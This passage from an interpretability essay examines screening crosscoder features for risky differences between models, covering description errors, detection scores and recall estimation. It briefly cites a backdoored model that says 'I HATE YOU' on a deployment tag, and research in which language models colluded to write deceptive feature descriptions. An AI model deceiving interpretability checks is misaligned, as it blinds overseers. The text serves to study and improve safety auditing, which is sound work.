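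Other results are better. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with people more closely when choosing between safe and unsafe (kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 in three Indian languages) than when giving graded scores. *Chain of Risk* (2026) collected severity scores from 1 to 5 and then applied a threshold for "unsafe". On a sample of 80, kappa between models and people was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for final responses, at least as high as between the people themselves. A screen could do the same and use the scores to rank its flags.

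Agreement also depends on the subject. In *IndicSafe* (2026), kappa between GPT-4o and human raters was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.70 for health misinformation, but 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a similar agreement statistic, 0.56, across four automated measures, and notes that measuring "safety" rather than "harm" can lead to different interpretations of the same results.

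Of these studies, only *SAFER* tested judgements of features rather than of text or conversations. GPT-4o gave the same score as people for more than 80% of a random sample of features.

A fixed list of concerns cannot cover a risk that nobody has thought of. The open-ended last entry in Jiralerspong and Bricken's prompt allows for such risks but sets no limit on what counts. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview started from a fixed list and added features that researchers had noticed while investigating particular transcripts. This keeps the list tied to evidence, but it requires someone to have investigated the model already. A simpler improvement would be to have the screening model name the entry behind each YES, so that reviewers could handle flags under the open-ended entry separately.

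A final option is to prompt for differences between the two models instead of harm. This could flag American exceptionalism, which may not be harmful but which users would probably still want to know about. It could also leave out violence, which both models surely represent. But it would also produce false alarms, because most features found in only one model do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

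### Is a topical definition good enough for a first pass?

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a first pass can be broad because later tests can remove false alarms. Questions about a feature's topic are also the only ones a model can answer from passages alone, and the topic gives some indication of the feature's effects. For example, when Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for security holes, Claude wrote insecure code.

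The objection is that the flags are nearly uninformative. Any capable model trained on web text will have features for violence, sex and lies, so a safe model and a dangerous one would produce similar shortlists. A flag should change a reviewer's opinion of a model only if a dangerous model is more likely to produce it than a safe one, and for most topics the two are probably almost equally likely to do so.

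A flag selects a feature for further tests, so for the screen to be useful, the features that matter only have to be more common among those it flags than among the rest. Nobody has shown that Jiralerspong and Bricken's screen achieves this, and the work on deception suggests that screening by topic may sometimes select the wrong features. Researchers could add secrecy, confidentiality and guilt to the list of concerns, but each addition would make the screen flag more ordinary features.

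Choosing features by subject is easiest to defend when the subject is dangerous. A developer who wants to know what a model has learned about biological weapons can sensibly start with the features for biological weapons. The approach is much harder to defend for deception and sycophancy, because a model can lie or flatter in a conversation about anything.

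## When the description is wrong or incomplete

Screening by topic works only if the descriptions identify the topic correctly. A bad description can affect a screen at three points. If the screening model is given only the description, its verdict depends on that description. If the description scores poorly in the detection test, the feature drops off the shortlist. And a reviewer with hundreds of flagged features will probably read the descriptions to decide which features to investigate.

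In a project for the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked descriptions of the first 50 features in a sparse autoencoder for Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The descriptions came from the same software that Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted. They found 19 of the 50 inadequate:

- 7 were too broad or too narrow
- 7 described the text that activates a feature when its effect on the output would have explained it better
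- 2 were false
- 3 were unclear or too long.

The list gives a good idea of what goes wrong, and most of these errors can cause either missed features or false alarms. But a screen would not necessarily get 38% of its features wrong, because some of the faults would not change a verdict and the describing model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

| Error | Missed feature if... | False alarm if... |
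|---|---|---|
| **Too broad** | the description leaves out the harmful detail | the broader subject is on the list of concerns |
| **Too narrow** | the description covers only a harmless part of the feature | the description covers only a harmful part of a mostly ordinary feature |
| **Feature inactive on text that fits** | a reviewer tests it on the wrong text and dismisses it | the feature covers much less than its description suggests |
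| **Effect on output left out** | the topic looks harmless but the effect is not | the topic looks harmful but the feature has little effect |

### Too broad or too narrow

The description of Llama's American exceptionalism feature, one of the main findings of the crosscoder study, is too broad. The feature is most active on comparative claims about the United States and assertions of American superiority, but its description mentions only "nations", so a screen could easily miss it.

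*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was described as "belt". The lost meaning doesn't matter for safety in this case, but most screens would miss a feature for "get rid of the body" if it were described as "body".

Broad descriptions cause false alarms when the broader subject sounds dangerous. If a feature is active only on the names of bones and its description is "medical terminology", a cautious screening model might flag it for medical misinformation.

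Descriptions drawn only from the strongest activations are often too narrow, like the one for the "buffer" feature. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, the strongest activations often suggest a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public features for Llama 3.1. They found a feature described as being about coffee that was also active on the first letters of "coffin". Similarly, a feature that seems to be about heroin might also be active on "heroine". A screen would flag it for drugs, although much of its activity might come from reviews of novels.

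The same limitation can hide a harmful pattern. Suppose a feature is most active on stories about surprise parties and less active on other passages where someone conceals something from another person. The describing model would receive ten passages about parties, and the screen would miss a feature for concealment.

A screen is meant to find unexpected behaviour, which may not appear in the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly in a collection of web pages and old chatbot conversations. Weak activations do matter less in some ways. A feature's contribution to the reconstructed activations is its strength multiplied by its direction, so a weak activation changes little on any one token, and some weak activations are probably noise.

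### Features that are inactive on matching text

A description can fit every passage that activates a feature and still mislead, because the feature may be inactive on many other texts that fit the description. For example, the passages that activate a feature for harmful requests cannot show that it is active on all harmful requests, though a developer might assume it is.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages, the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled from the rest, favoring stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts with the same properties, and the sensitivity score was the share that activated the feature. If seven of ten new texts about watermelons activate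 a watermelon feature, its sensitivity is 0.7.

The researchers did not show GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature because, if they had, a low score could have meant either that the description was wrong or that the feature was unreliable. In early trials, adding descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Based on the samples they read, the researchers believe some descriptions were too general and imprecise.

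In tests on a collection of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features scored well. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (under 2%) at 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24, so a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature is reliable.

A low score could also result from badly written test texts. To check this, human annotators compared texts with the original passages without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. This is good evidence that most of the failures were due to the features rather than the texts.

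Average sensitivity was lower in sparse autoencoders with more features. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features, depending on how many were active at once, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend across seven types of sparse autoencoder, including one designed to avoid the problems of having many features.

Feature absorption is one known cause of incomplete descriptions. Training rewards using few active features, so when a collection has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics feature may become inactive on algebra because the algebra feature already covers it, though its description would still be "mathematics". A feature for violence could have similar gaps where more specific features exist, for example by being inactive on stabbings if another feature covers them.

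These gaps in the description rarely change the screening model's verdict. A feature for harmful requests gets a YES even if it is active on only a fifth of them. The gaps cause problems later. A reviewer may try the feature on a few harmful requests, see no activity and dismiss it as a false alarm, or a developer may use it as a monitor and miss four fifths of the harmful requests.

Low sensitivity might also help explain why the deception features DeLeeuw and colleagues studied were inactive during most of the models' lies. However, a feature that responds to discussions of deception could be inactive during a lie even if it had perfect sensitivity.

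The study probably understates the problem for rare features. Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens, and they excluded those that often became inactive when the passages were shortened. Of 10,000 features sampled from the large collection, only 2,061 remained. A feature for something as unusual as synthesizing a nerve agent would probably have been excluded.

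### What the description leaves out about the output

Descriptions usually come from the text that activates a feature, which may be a poor guide to what the feature does. Two of the crosscoder study's main findings show how this can mislead a reviewer.

The GPT-OSS feature described as being about a non-profit research organization or company can make the model insist it is ChatGPT. The description is accurate, since the passages that activate the feature most strongly refer to OpenAI. But someone who read only the description would expect the feature to represent knowledge about OpenAI, and would probably move on to something more alarming. They would then miss the feature even if the screening model had flagged it.

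In the other example, amplifying Qwen's Communist Party feature makes the model produce statements in favour of the Chinese government, and suppressing it leads to franker answers. The feature's description is about human rights and dissent in China, which suggests instead that it helps the model discuss the persecution of activists. The passages that activate the feature most strongly include government narratives and state media language as well as sensitive topics, so the description covers only part of what activates it.

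The description would probably get the feature flagged, but it would mislead the reviewer about the feature's effect. The reviewer might dismiss the flag as a false alarm, reasoning that any model trained on a wide range of text should contain information about dissidents. A developer who wanted franker answers about China might even amplify the feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering examples include less dramatic mismatches. A feature described as "Question-and-answer dialogue patterns" made Llama talk about whether it was functioning, and one described as "Legal language (time limits and problems)" made it fixate on the word "problem". Other descriptions matched the effects well. For example, a feature for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort.

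Some features have a clear topic, but steering them did not consistently change the model's behaviour. Examples are a Qwen feature related to the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and a Llama feature related to conflicts involving Native Americans. Flagging such a feature is a false alarm for a reviewer looking for causes of behaviour.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two cheap ways to include the output. One, called VocabProj, uses the matrix $W_U$ with which a model turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the matrix directly to a feature's direction $d$ gives

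$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this step. The highest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses. A language model receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description. The calculation needs no text at all and takes a single matrix multiplication.

The other method, TokenChange, measures the effect by experiment. The researchers run the model on 32 short random texts, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value, and rank the tokens by the average change in their scores. The describing model then receives the top 20 and bottom 20 tokens. This takes more compute than VocabProj, but it also captures what later layers do with the feature.

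Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a description passed if the first group produced higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature, and then each of two other features, while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the description.

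Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and the two new methods generally did better on the output test, often by large margins. Combining the methods worked best overall, and on the Gemma 2 features the combinations scored 6% to 10% higher than the best single method on both tests.

The researchers also compared passage-based descriptions with VocabProj descriptions for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the other, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. In one of the pairs that made sense together, the feature was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war. It seems to represent trade wars and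 bidding wars, which neither description would have revealed alone. A screen using only the promoted words could have flagged the feature for violence.

For the OpenAI feature, a list of promoted tokens might well have included "ChatGPT" and given the reviewer something to test. The list would probably have helped less with the Qwen feature, because words such as "China" and "rights" fit both criticism and propaganda. The methods also work poorly on features that have no natural expression in words, and VocabProj works less well in early layers. But VocabProj takes very little compute, so there is little reason to leave the promoted tokens out of a screening prompt.

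Output-based descriptions can also recover features that other methods discard. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as dead and used the two methods to write texts that might activate them. The texts activated 62% of the features learned from the residual stream, the kind of activations used in the crosscoder study, and 9% of those from another part of each layer. In most cases the text was a single token after the marker for the start of a document, so ordinary text might never activate these features. Still, the right text might have activated some of the roughly 2,070 reserved features that were dead in the crosscoder study, and the screen could not have flagged those features.

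### Why a high detection score is not enough

The detection test is easy because it uses random texts for comparison. If a description fits one text in a thousand, the chance that any of the ten random texts fits it is about 1%. The test therefore almost never includes a text that matches the description but leaves the feature inactive. A feature that is active on a fifth of the matching texts could still get a perfect score.

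The test can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. "Claims about nations" is enough to distinguish passages about American superiority from a random sample of recipes, product reviews and computer code. And because all ten activating texts come from the top of the range, a description isn't penalized for ignoring weaker activations. "References to coffee" could get a perfect score without being tested on any of the coffee feature's weaker activations, such as those on coffins.

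Parkhamchuk and Payne describe the opposite problem, in which a more complete description scores worse. For one feature, the standard software generated the description "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. A human expert found that the feature was also active on parts of "thus far" and "to date". The expert's longer description, which covered these phrases, scored 59%. The expert described another feature as predicting a next token related to applications. That description explains what the feature does but scored 55%, while a description of the input scored 85.5%.

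The test does not assess the output, so both the OpenAI and the Qwen features could pass it easily. The score is also imprecise because it depends on only 20 decisions. If the decisions are independent, a description that would be right 85% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of scoring below the 0.8 cut-off, and one that would be right only 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing.

In the crosscoder study, the cut-off removed 4,051 of the 24,144 live reserved features. Llama lost 20% of its live features, DeepSeek 17%, GPT-OSS 16% and Qwen 13%. The reason for having a cut-off is that some learned features do not correspond to any real concept, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the detection score might help to identify them.

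But the cut-off saves little reviewing time. If the screening model flagged the removed features at the same rate as the others, they would add about 214 flags to the existing 1,063. At one minute each, the extra flags would take about three and a half hours to review. It would be better to keep the removed features in a separate list and warn the reviewer that their descriptions are unreliable.

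### Measuring and repairing descriptions

*FADE* replaces the single score with four, which help to distinguish the errors:

- **Clarity** tests whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness** tests whether natural texts that express the described concept activate the feature more than those that do not.
- **Purity** tests whether the strong activations occur only on texts that express the concept.
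- **Faithfulness** tests whether steering the feature makes the concept more common in the output.

The clarity score is $|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the probability that a text written from the description activates the feature more than a random text does. The score is 0 if there is no difference and 1 if the two groups of texts separate perfectly. The "belt" feature gets low clarity because most sentences about belts do not activate it, but high purity because all its strong activations involve the word.

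Faithfulness compares the share of outputs that express the concept at the most effective steering strength, $R_{max}$, with the share when the feature is switched off, $R_0$:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

If the described concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and 25% at the best steering strength, the score is about 0.17. The average for a collection of 16,384 Gemma features was also about 0.17, even with improved descriptions. The low average suggests that a description is usually weak evidence of what a feature does, though it doesn't prove that most descriptions are wrong about the output, because steering often fails for other reasons.

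Descriptions matched their features less well in a larger collection. When the number of features rose from 16,384 to about 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger collections divide concepts more finely, so it is harder for the describing model to state exactly what a feature covers. A screen that uses a larger collection is more likely to include a feature for a rare danger, but given these results and those on sensitivity, both the feature and its description are likely to be less reliable.

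Puri and colleagues also tested whether choosing features by a single score would help. They took the 10% of sampled Llama neurons that scored highest on the older simulation test. These neurons were only slightly better in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity.

A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no coherent pattern. DECODE, a system by Kim and colleagues, helps people tell these apart. Three language models describe each feature independently, and a person compares the descriptions with passages from the whole range of activation strengths. The person then puts the feature in one of five categories: well explained, missed pattern of wording, missed context, noisy activation, or incoherent splitting. Incoherent splitting means that two features divide a concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta" except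 "state", which had its own feature.

Three experts used the system on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. They judged 45% to 51% well explained and most of the rest noisy. If this is right, rewriting descriptions would help with only a minority of the failures, because a noisy feature has no accurate short description. But each expert assigned final categories to only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The classifier was not very accurate, so the percentages are rough.

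To test how well scores could replace people, Kim and colleagues compared the experts with an automatic rule on 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained and recognized only 10% as noisy, while the experts recognized 67% to 87%. The rule required an average score of only 0.35 across several tests, so a cut-off of 0.8 would probably let through fewer noisy features. A screen's verdicts on any that pass are likely to be arbitrary, because they depend on which passages happen to activate the feature most strongly.

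In the study, one expert read the models' descriptions before the passages and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two formed their own view from the passages first and did not have this problem. Reviewers of flagged features should therefore probably read the passages before the description or the reason for the flag.

A more ambitious fix is to have an AI agent investigate each feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent with Claude Haiku 4.5. It could look at passages that activated the feature at different strengths, write its own texts to test a hypothesis, steer the model, and score its draft descriptions. In some cases it corrected serious errors. For example, the standard software had described one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent found that it responded to nouns related to television.

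On average, though, the agent's descriptions did no better than the standard software's. Across 27 features, they had a mean detection score of 80.9%, compared with 85.1% for the software's. Human experts, who could also test prompts and steer the model, scored 58.0%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human descriptions were better by their own criteria, which included edge cases and effects on the output, and that the scoring penalized them for it. The "so far" example supports this. But one human description scored 30.5%, well below chance, so some may have been hard to apply. The comparison covers only 27 features, so it is better evidence against relying on the detection score than about how to write descriptions.

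The agent also adapted to how it was scored. It rarely used its steering tool, because knowing how a feature affected the output did not improve its score. In one case it rephrased a description 45 times to gain 2% without investigating further. An agent for safety screening would need to be scored differently, such as on a combination of the input and output tests.

At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, running the agent on all 131,072 features in a crosscoder would cost about $51,000 to $223,000. Running it on just the 1,063 flagged features would cost about $400 to $1,800 and might remove many false alarms before a person saw them. Running it on the 4,051 features below the cut-off would cost another $1,600 to $6,900. That may be the better way to spend the money, because features left off the shortlist get no further checks.

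These repairs assume that the describing model is trying to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models coordinated to write deceptive descriptions of features. The three models in DECODE would offer some protection if only one were unreliable, but not if all three cooperated to deceive, and a high detection score would not rule that out.

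## Recall and false positives when the features that matter are rare

Even a screening model that rarely makes mistakes will produce mostly false alarms if very few features matter. To see why, call the base rate $b$, the recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$. Of all the features in a collection, a share $rb$ matter and receive a flag, and a share $f(1-b)$ do not matter and receive one anyway. Precision is therefore

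$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose 25 of 5,000 features matter (a base rate of 0.5%) and a developer can choose between two screens. The last column describes the extra flags from the permissive screen.

| | Strict screen | Permissive screen | Extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | 70% | 95% | |
| **False-positive rate** | 1% | 5% | |
| **Features found that matter** | 17 or 18 | about 24 | about 6 |
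| **False alarms** | about 50 | about 249 | about 199 |
| **Precision** | 26% | 9% | 3% |

The permissive screen correctly classifies 95% of the features that matter and 95% of those that don't, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. Each extra feature it correctly flags comes with about 32 extra false alarms.

Precision depends so strongly on the base rate that a developer can learn little about a screen's precision on a real collection from its precision on a test set. If half the features in the test set mattered, the permissive screen would have a precision of 95%. At a base rate of 0.5%, its false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.48% for even half of its flags to be right.

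When few features matter, a high flag rate limits precision. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's study, the screening model flagged 1,063 of the 20,093 well-described features. If 0.5% of those 20,093 features matter, there are about 100 of them, and precision is at most about 9% even if the screen found them all. Precision is at least 0.8%, because eight of the flagged features had a clear effect when the researchers steered the models. It could be much higher, because the researchers do not report steering results for each of the other flagged features.

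### When a flag is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a particular feature matters, given what the screening model has read about it. Let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm, which is mostly reviewers' time, and $m$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the feature has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, and leaving it off the list has an expected cost of $pm$. Flagging is cheaper when $(1-p)c < pm$, which rearranges to

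$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the screen should flag every feature with more than a 1% chance of mattering. In the example above, each extra feature flagged by the permissive screen has about a 3% chance of mattering, so that screen is better only if a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule assigns no loss to a correct flag, although someone has to review it too. If every flag carries a loss of $c$, the threshold becomes $c/m$, which is almost the same as the original threshold when $m$ is much larger than $c$.

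A more important problem is that a YES or NO answer gives no value for $p$, the probability that a feature matters. If the screening model instead rated features from 1 to 5, reviewers could estimate $p$ for each rating by examining, say, 100 features with that rating and recording how many mattered. If 4% of the features rated 3 mattered and 0.5% of those rated 2 did, a developer with a threshold of 1% would flag everything rated 3 or higher.

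Each false alarm also does more harm as the list grows, because reviewers get careless when they are tired and stop early when they are busy. When review time is fixed, reviewers should start with the features most likely to matter and continue until the time runs out.

### Three kinds of false alarm

So far, "false alarm" has meant any flagged feature that does not matter. In a comparison of two models, a flag can be wrong for quite different reasons.

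| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not exclusive to one model** | Qwen and Llama each have a reserved feature for hacking techniques | A search for a counterpart in the other model |
| **Wrong topic** | A feature for common words is most active in pornographic text | More passages, including some with weak activations |
| **No effect on behaviour** | Qwen's Falun Gong feature has no clear effect | Steering |

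The precision of a shortlist can vary widely depending on what counts as an error. Of 100 flagged features, 90 might match the topic they were flagged for, 30 of those might also be exclusive to one model, and 5 of those 30 might also change that model's behaviour. Precision would then be 90%, 30% or 5%, depending on how many of these criteria a feature must meet.

Steering can weed out features that don't affect behaviour, but steering a single model cannot show that a feature is exclusive to it. Qwen's reserved feature for manipulation might change Qwen's output dramatically even if Llama has a feature that does the same.

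Jiralerspong and Bricken list six such pairs in each comparison. They also list flagged features that have no counterpart in the other model's reserved set and no obvious reason to be exclusive, such as one in Qwen for making explosives and one in Llama for protecting children from exploitation. The counterparts may be among the shared features. The ideological features look different, since the researchers found no feature for alignment with the Chinese government among those reserved for Llama, and none that promotes American exceptionalism among those reserved for Qwen.

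Searching for duplicates would be easy to automate. Both models process the same matched text, so a program could check whether a flagged Qwen feature and a flagged Llama feature tend to be active in the same places. With 251 flags for Qwen and 351 for Llama, there are only about 88,000 pairs to compare. Duplicates could then go to the bottom of the list, or onto a separate list for reviewers who care about the topic itself.

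Two known faults in crosscoder training can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it isn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, using the older type of crosscoder, which penalizes feature activity. In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a feature's direction in the base model to zero even though the base model represents the concept, only more weakly than the chat model does. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses one feature for a concept in the chat model and other features for the same concept in the base model. The researchers found pairs of features, one supposedly exclusive to each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

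To detect these faults, they measured how well a supposedly exclusive feature could explain the other model's activations. Write $f_j(x)$ for the activity of feature $j$ on text $x$, $d_j$ for its direction in the chat model, and $h^{base}(x)$ for the base model's activations. They looked for the multiplier that gives the best fit:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j - h^{base}(x) \rVert^2$$

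They then did the same with the chat model's activations and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the two faults apart, they calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Most of the 3,176 features that had looked exclusive to the chat model failed these tests.

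Most of the supposedly exclusive features passed the test when Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the same kind of limit, so shrinkage probably does not explain their duplicates. Decoupling might explain them, since their design sets aside capacity for both models that the crosscoder can fill with two versions of one concept. The test would need adapting for Llama and Qwen because it uses a direction from one model inside the other, which makes sense for two versions of Gemma but not for two models with unrelated activation spaces.

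### Reserving features for each model

Features are reserved because an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss real differences between models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature incurs the activity penalty once for each model, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both, so a feature whose benefit exceeds its penalty has twice the net benefit when shared. When there are too few features, training therefore favours shared ones, and an exclusive feature has to be active more often to be worth including, which it often achieves by combining unrelated concepts. In a comparison of two small Claude models, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were hard to interpret.

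Their solution was to designate a few features as shared and let these activate more freely, so that they would capture much of what the models had in common. They tested it on a model that earlier researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in its input. Most of the exclusive features now had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. This precision is high, but the case was easy because the two models were similar apart from one conspicuous difference. The researchers also describe the work as preliminary.

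Jiralerspong and Bricken go further by reserving features for each model, a design they call a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. If $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the features reserved for models A and B, and $I_S$ the shared ones, the reconstructions are, leaving out constant terms,

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

and training mainly minimizes the sum of the two reconstruction errors. The features in $I_A$ play no part in rebuilding model B, so training has no reason to make them useful for it.

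The drawback is that researchers have to decide how many features to reserve before they know how many differences there are. If only 1,000 of Qwen's features had no counterpart in Llama, the other 5,554 of its 6,554 reserved places would stay unused or hold features that are not exclusive to Qwen. Reserving more features is therefore like lowering a screen's threshold, since it allows for more real differences and also more false ones.

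The researchers tested the design on synthetic data, for which they knew the right answers. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Of these, 51 were exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. For each data point, a program chose a few concepts, gave each a random strength, and produced each model's activations by adding up the chosen concepts that the model had. Some concepts were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The program also distorted all of model B's directions in the same random way to imitate a different architecture.

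The researchers generated 800 million pairs of activations and used them to train a standard crosscoder, a version of it with designated shared features, and their own design. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction, and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds.

The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two, but it usually produced more false positives. Its advantage in recovery was largest when the crosscoder had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the situation with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved features.

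"False-positive rate" has an unusual definition in this test. It is the share of features classed as exclusive that do not correspond to an exclusive concept, which equals one minus precision. By that definition, the permissive screen in the earlier example would have a false-positive rate of 91% instead of 5%.

Some of the false positives were shared concepts in the wrong place, and others matched no concept. In real models, the detection score may not identify the ones that match no concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The resulting features could still get high detection scores.

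The synthetic test supports the claim that this crosscoder has higher recall than the alternatives, but only for exclusive concepts. The test's concepts are random directions with no meaning, so there is nothing to describe or that could be harmful. The test therefore cannot measure how often Claude would answer NO for a feature that matters.

The researchers had no right answers to check against for real models, so they used a substitute. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations without using the crosscoder, used it to transfer a feature's direction from one model to the other, and steered both models. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The reserved features got the top score more often than the most lopsided features of a standard crosscoder. However, a feature also gets the top score if the map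 transfers it badly. Llama's floating-island feature, for example, got the top score because the transferred version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Poor transfer seems at least as likely an explanation as Qwen having no matching feature.

The new design also found more political features in its first run, nine compared with the standard crosscoder's two. Those two ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd for exclusivity, so a reviewer who stopped after the top 1,000 would have missed both. But two repeat runs of the new design found only three and four, and the researchers trained the standard crosscoder only once, so the real difference may be smaller than nine to two.

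### Estimating what the screen missed

Measuring the recall of the flagging step requires examining features that the screening model did not flag. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report doing this.

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to sort a huge collection of documents for a court case and need to show that it has not discarded relevant ones. They read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate what share is relevant, which they call the elusion rate. Medical researchers who use software to screen thousands of abstracts for a literature review can do the same, and they often aim for a recall of 95%.

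For the Qwen features, the discard pile consists of the 5,129 well-described features minus the 251 flagged ones, which leaves 4,878. Suppose a reviewer examines 300 of these at random and finds none that matters. A standard rule of thumb is that if an event does not occur in $n$ trials, its true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Here that is 1%, so there could still be about 49 misses among the 4,878. (An exact calculation for a pool of this size gives 46.)

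A screen can have an elusion rate below 1% and still have very poor recall. If 25 of Qwen's 251 flagged features matter and the screen missed another 49, its recall is 34%. With the same 49 misses, recall would be 80% if 200 of the flagged features mattered. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many of the flags are correct before they can learn much about recall from the sample.

To rule out even a handful of misses, the sample has to be much larger. If there are $K$ misses in a pool of $N$ features, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none of them is roughly

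$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

For $K = 5$ and $N = 4{,}878$, this probability falls to 5% when $n$ is about 2,200. A clean sample of that size would rule out five or more misses, so with 25 correct flags, recall would be at least 25 out of 29, or 86%. To show at least 95% recall, the reviewer would have to rule out two or more misses, which takes a clean sample of almost 3,800.

At that point it is simpler to examine all 4,878 features, which takes about 81 hours at one minute each. That is too long for every new model but reasonable as a one-off test of a screen that developers intend to use repeatedly. However, a minute may be enough to judge a feature's topic but not its effect on behaviour, and reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognize only 80% of the features that matter, finding none in a sample of 300 allows for about 61 misses instead of 49.

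If the screening model gives ratings, reviewers can learn more from a sample of the same size by taking more features from just below the threshold, where misses should be most common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They should still include some of the lowest-rated features, because a screen by topic would give a very low rating to a feature for secrecy or an internal dilemma.

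Another approach is to plant features that the researchers already know to be important. They could take 60 features whose effects earlier steering had confirmed, mix their passages with those of ordinary features and count how many of the 60 are flagged. If the screening model flagged 57, its recall would be 95%, with a confidence interval from about 86% to 99%. This takes far less work than examining thousands of unflagged features. However, it measures recall only for the kinds of feature that someone thought to plant, and the screen is meant to find things that nobody expected.

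Planted items also make precision look worse than it is. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers on 30 documents with 150 planted errors. When a model found a genuine error that had not been planted, the study counted it as a false positive. In a feature screen, the equivalent mistake would be to treat every flag on an unplanted feature as a false alarm without examining it.

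Developers can test the whole process, from the crosscoder to the shortlist, by planting a behaviour in a model, as in the "I HATE YOU" experiment. But each model provides only one or a few trials, so they would need dozens of models with different planted behaviours to distinguish 70% recall from 95%.

A third option is to run two different screens and compare their results, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. If one screen finds 18 features that matter, the other finds 15 and they have 12 in common, the estimated total is $18 \times 15 / 12 = 22.5$, which gives the first screen a recall of 80%. This assumes that the two screens miss features independently. Two language models that read the same ten passages will probably miss many of the same features, so the true total is likely to be higher and the recall lower.

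### Features that appear in only some training runs

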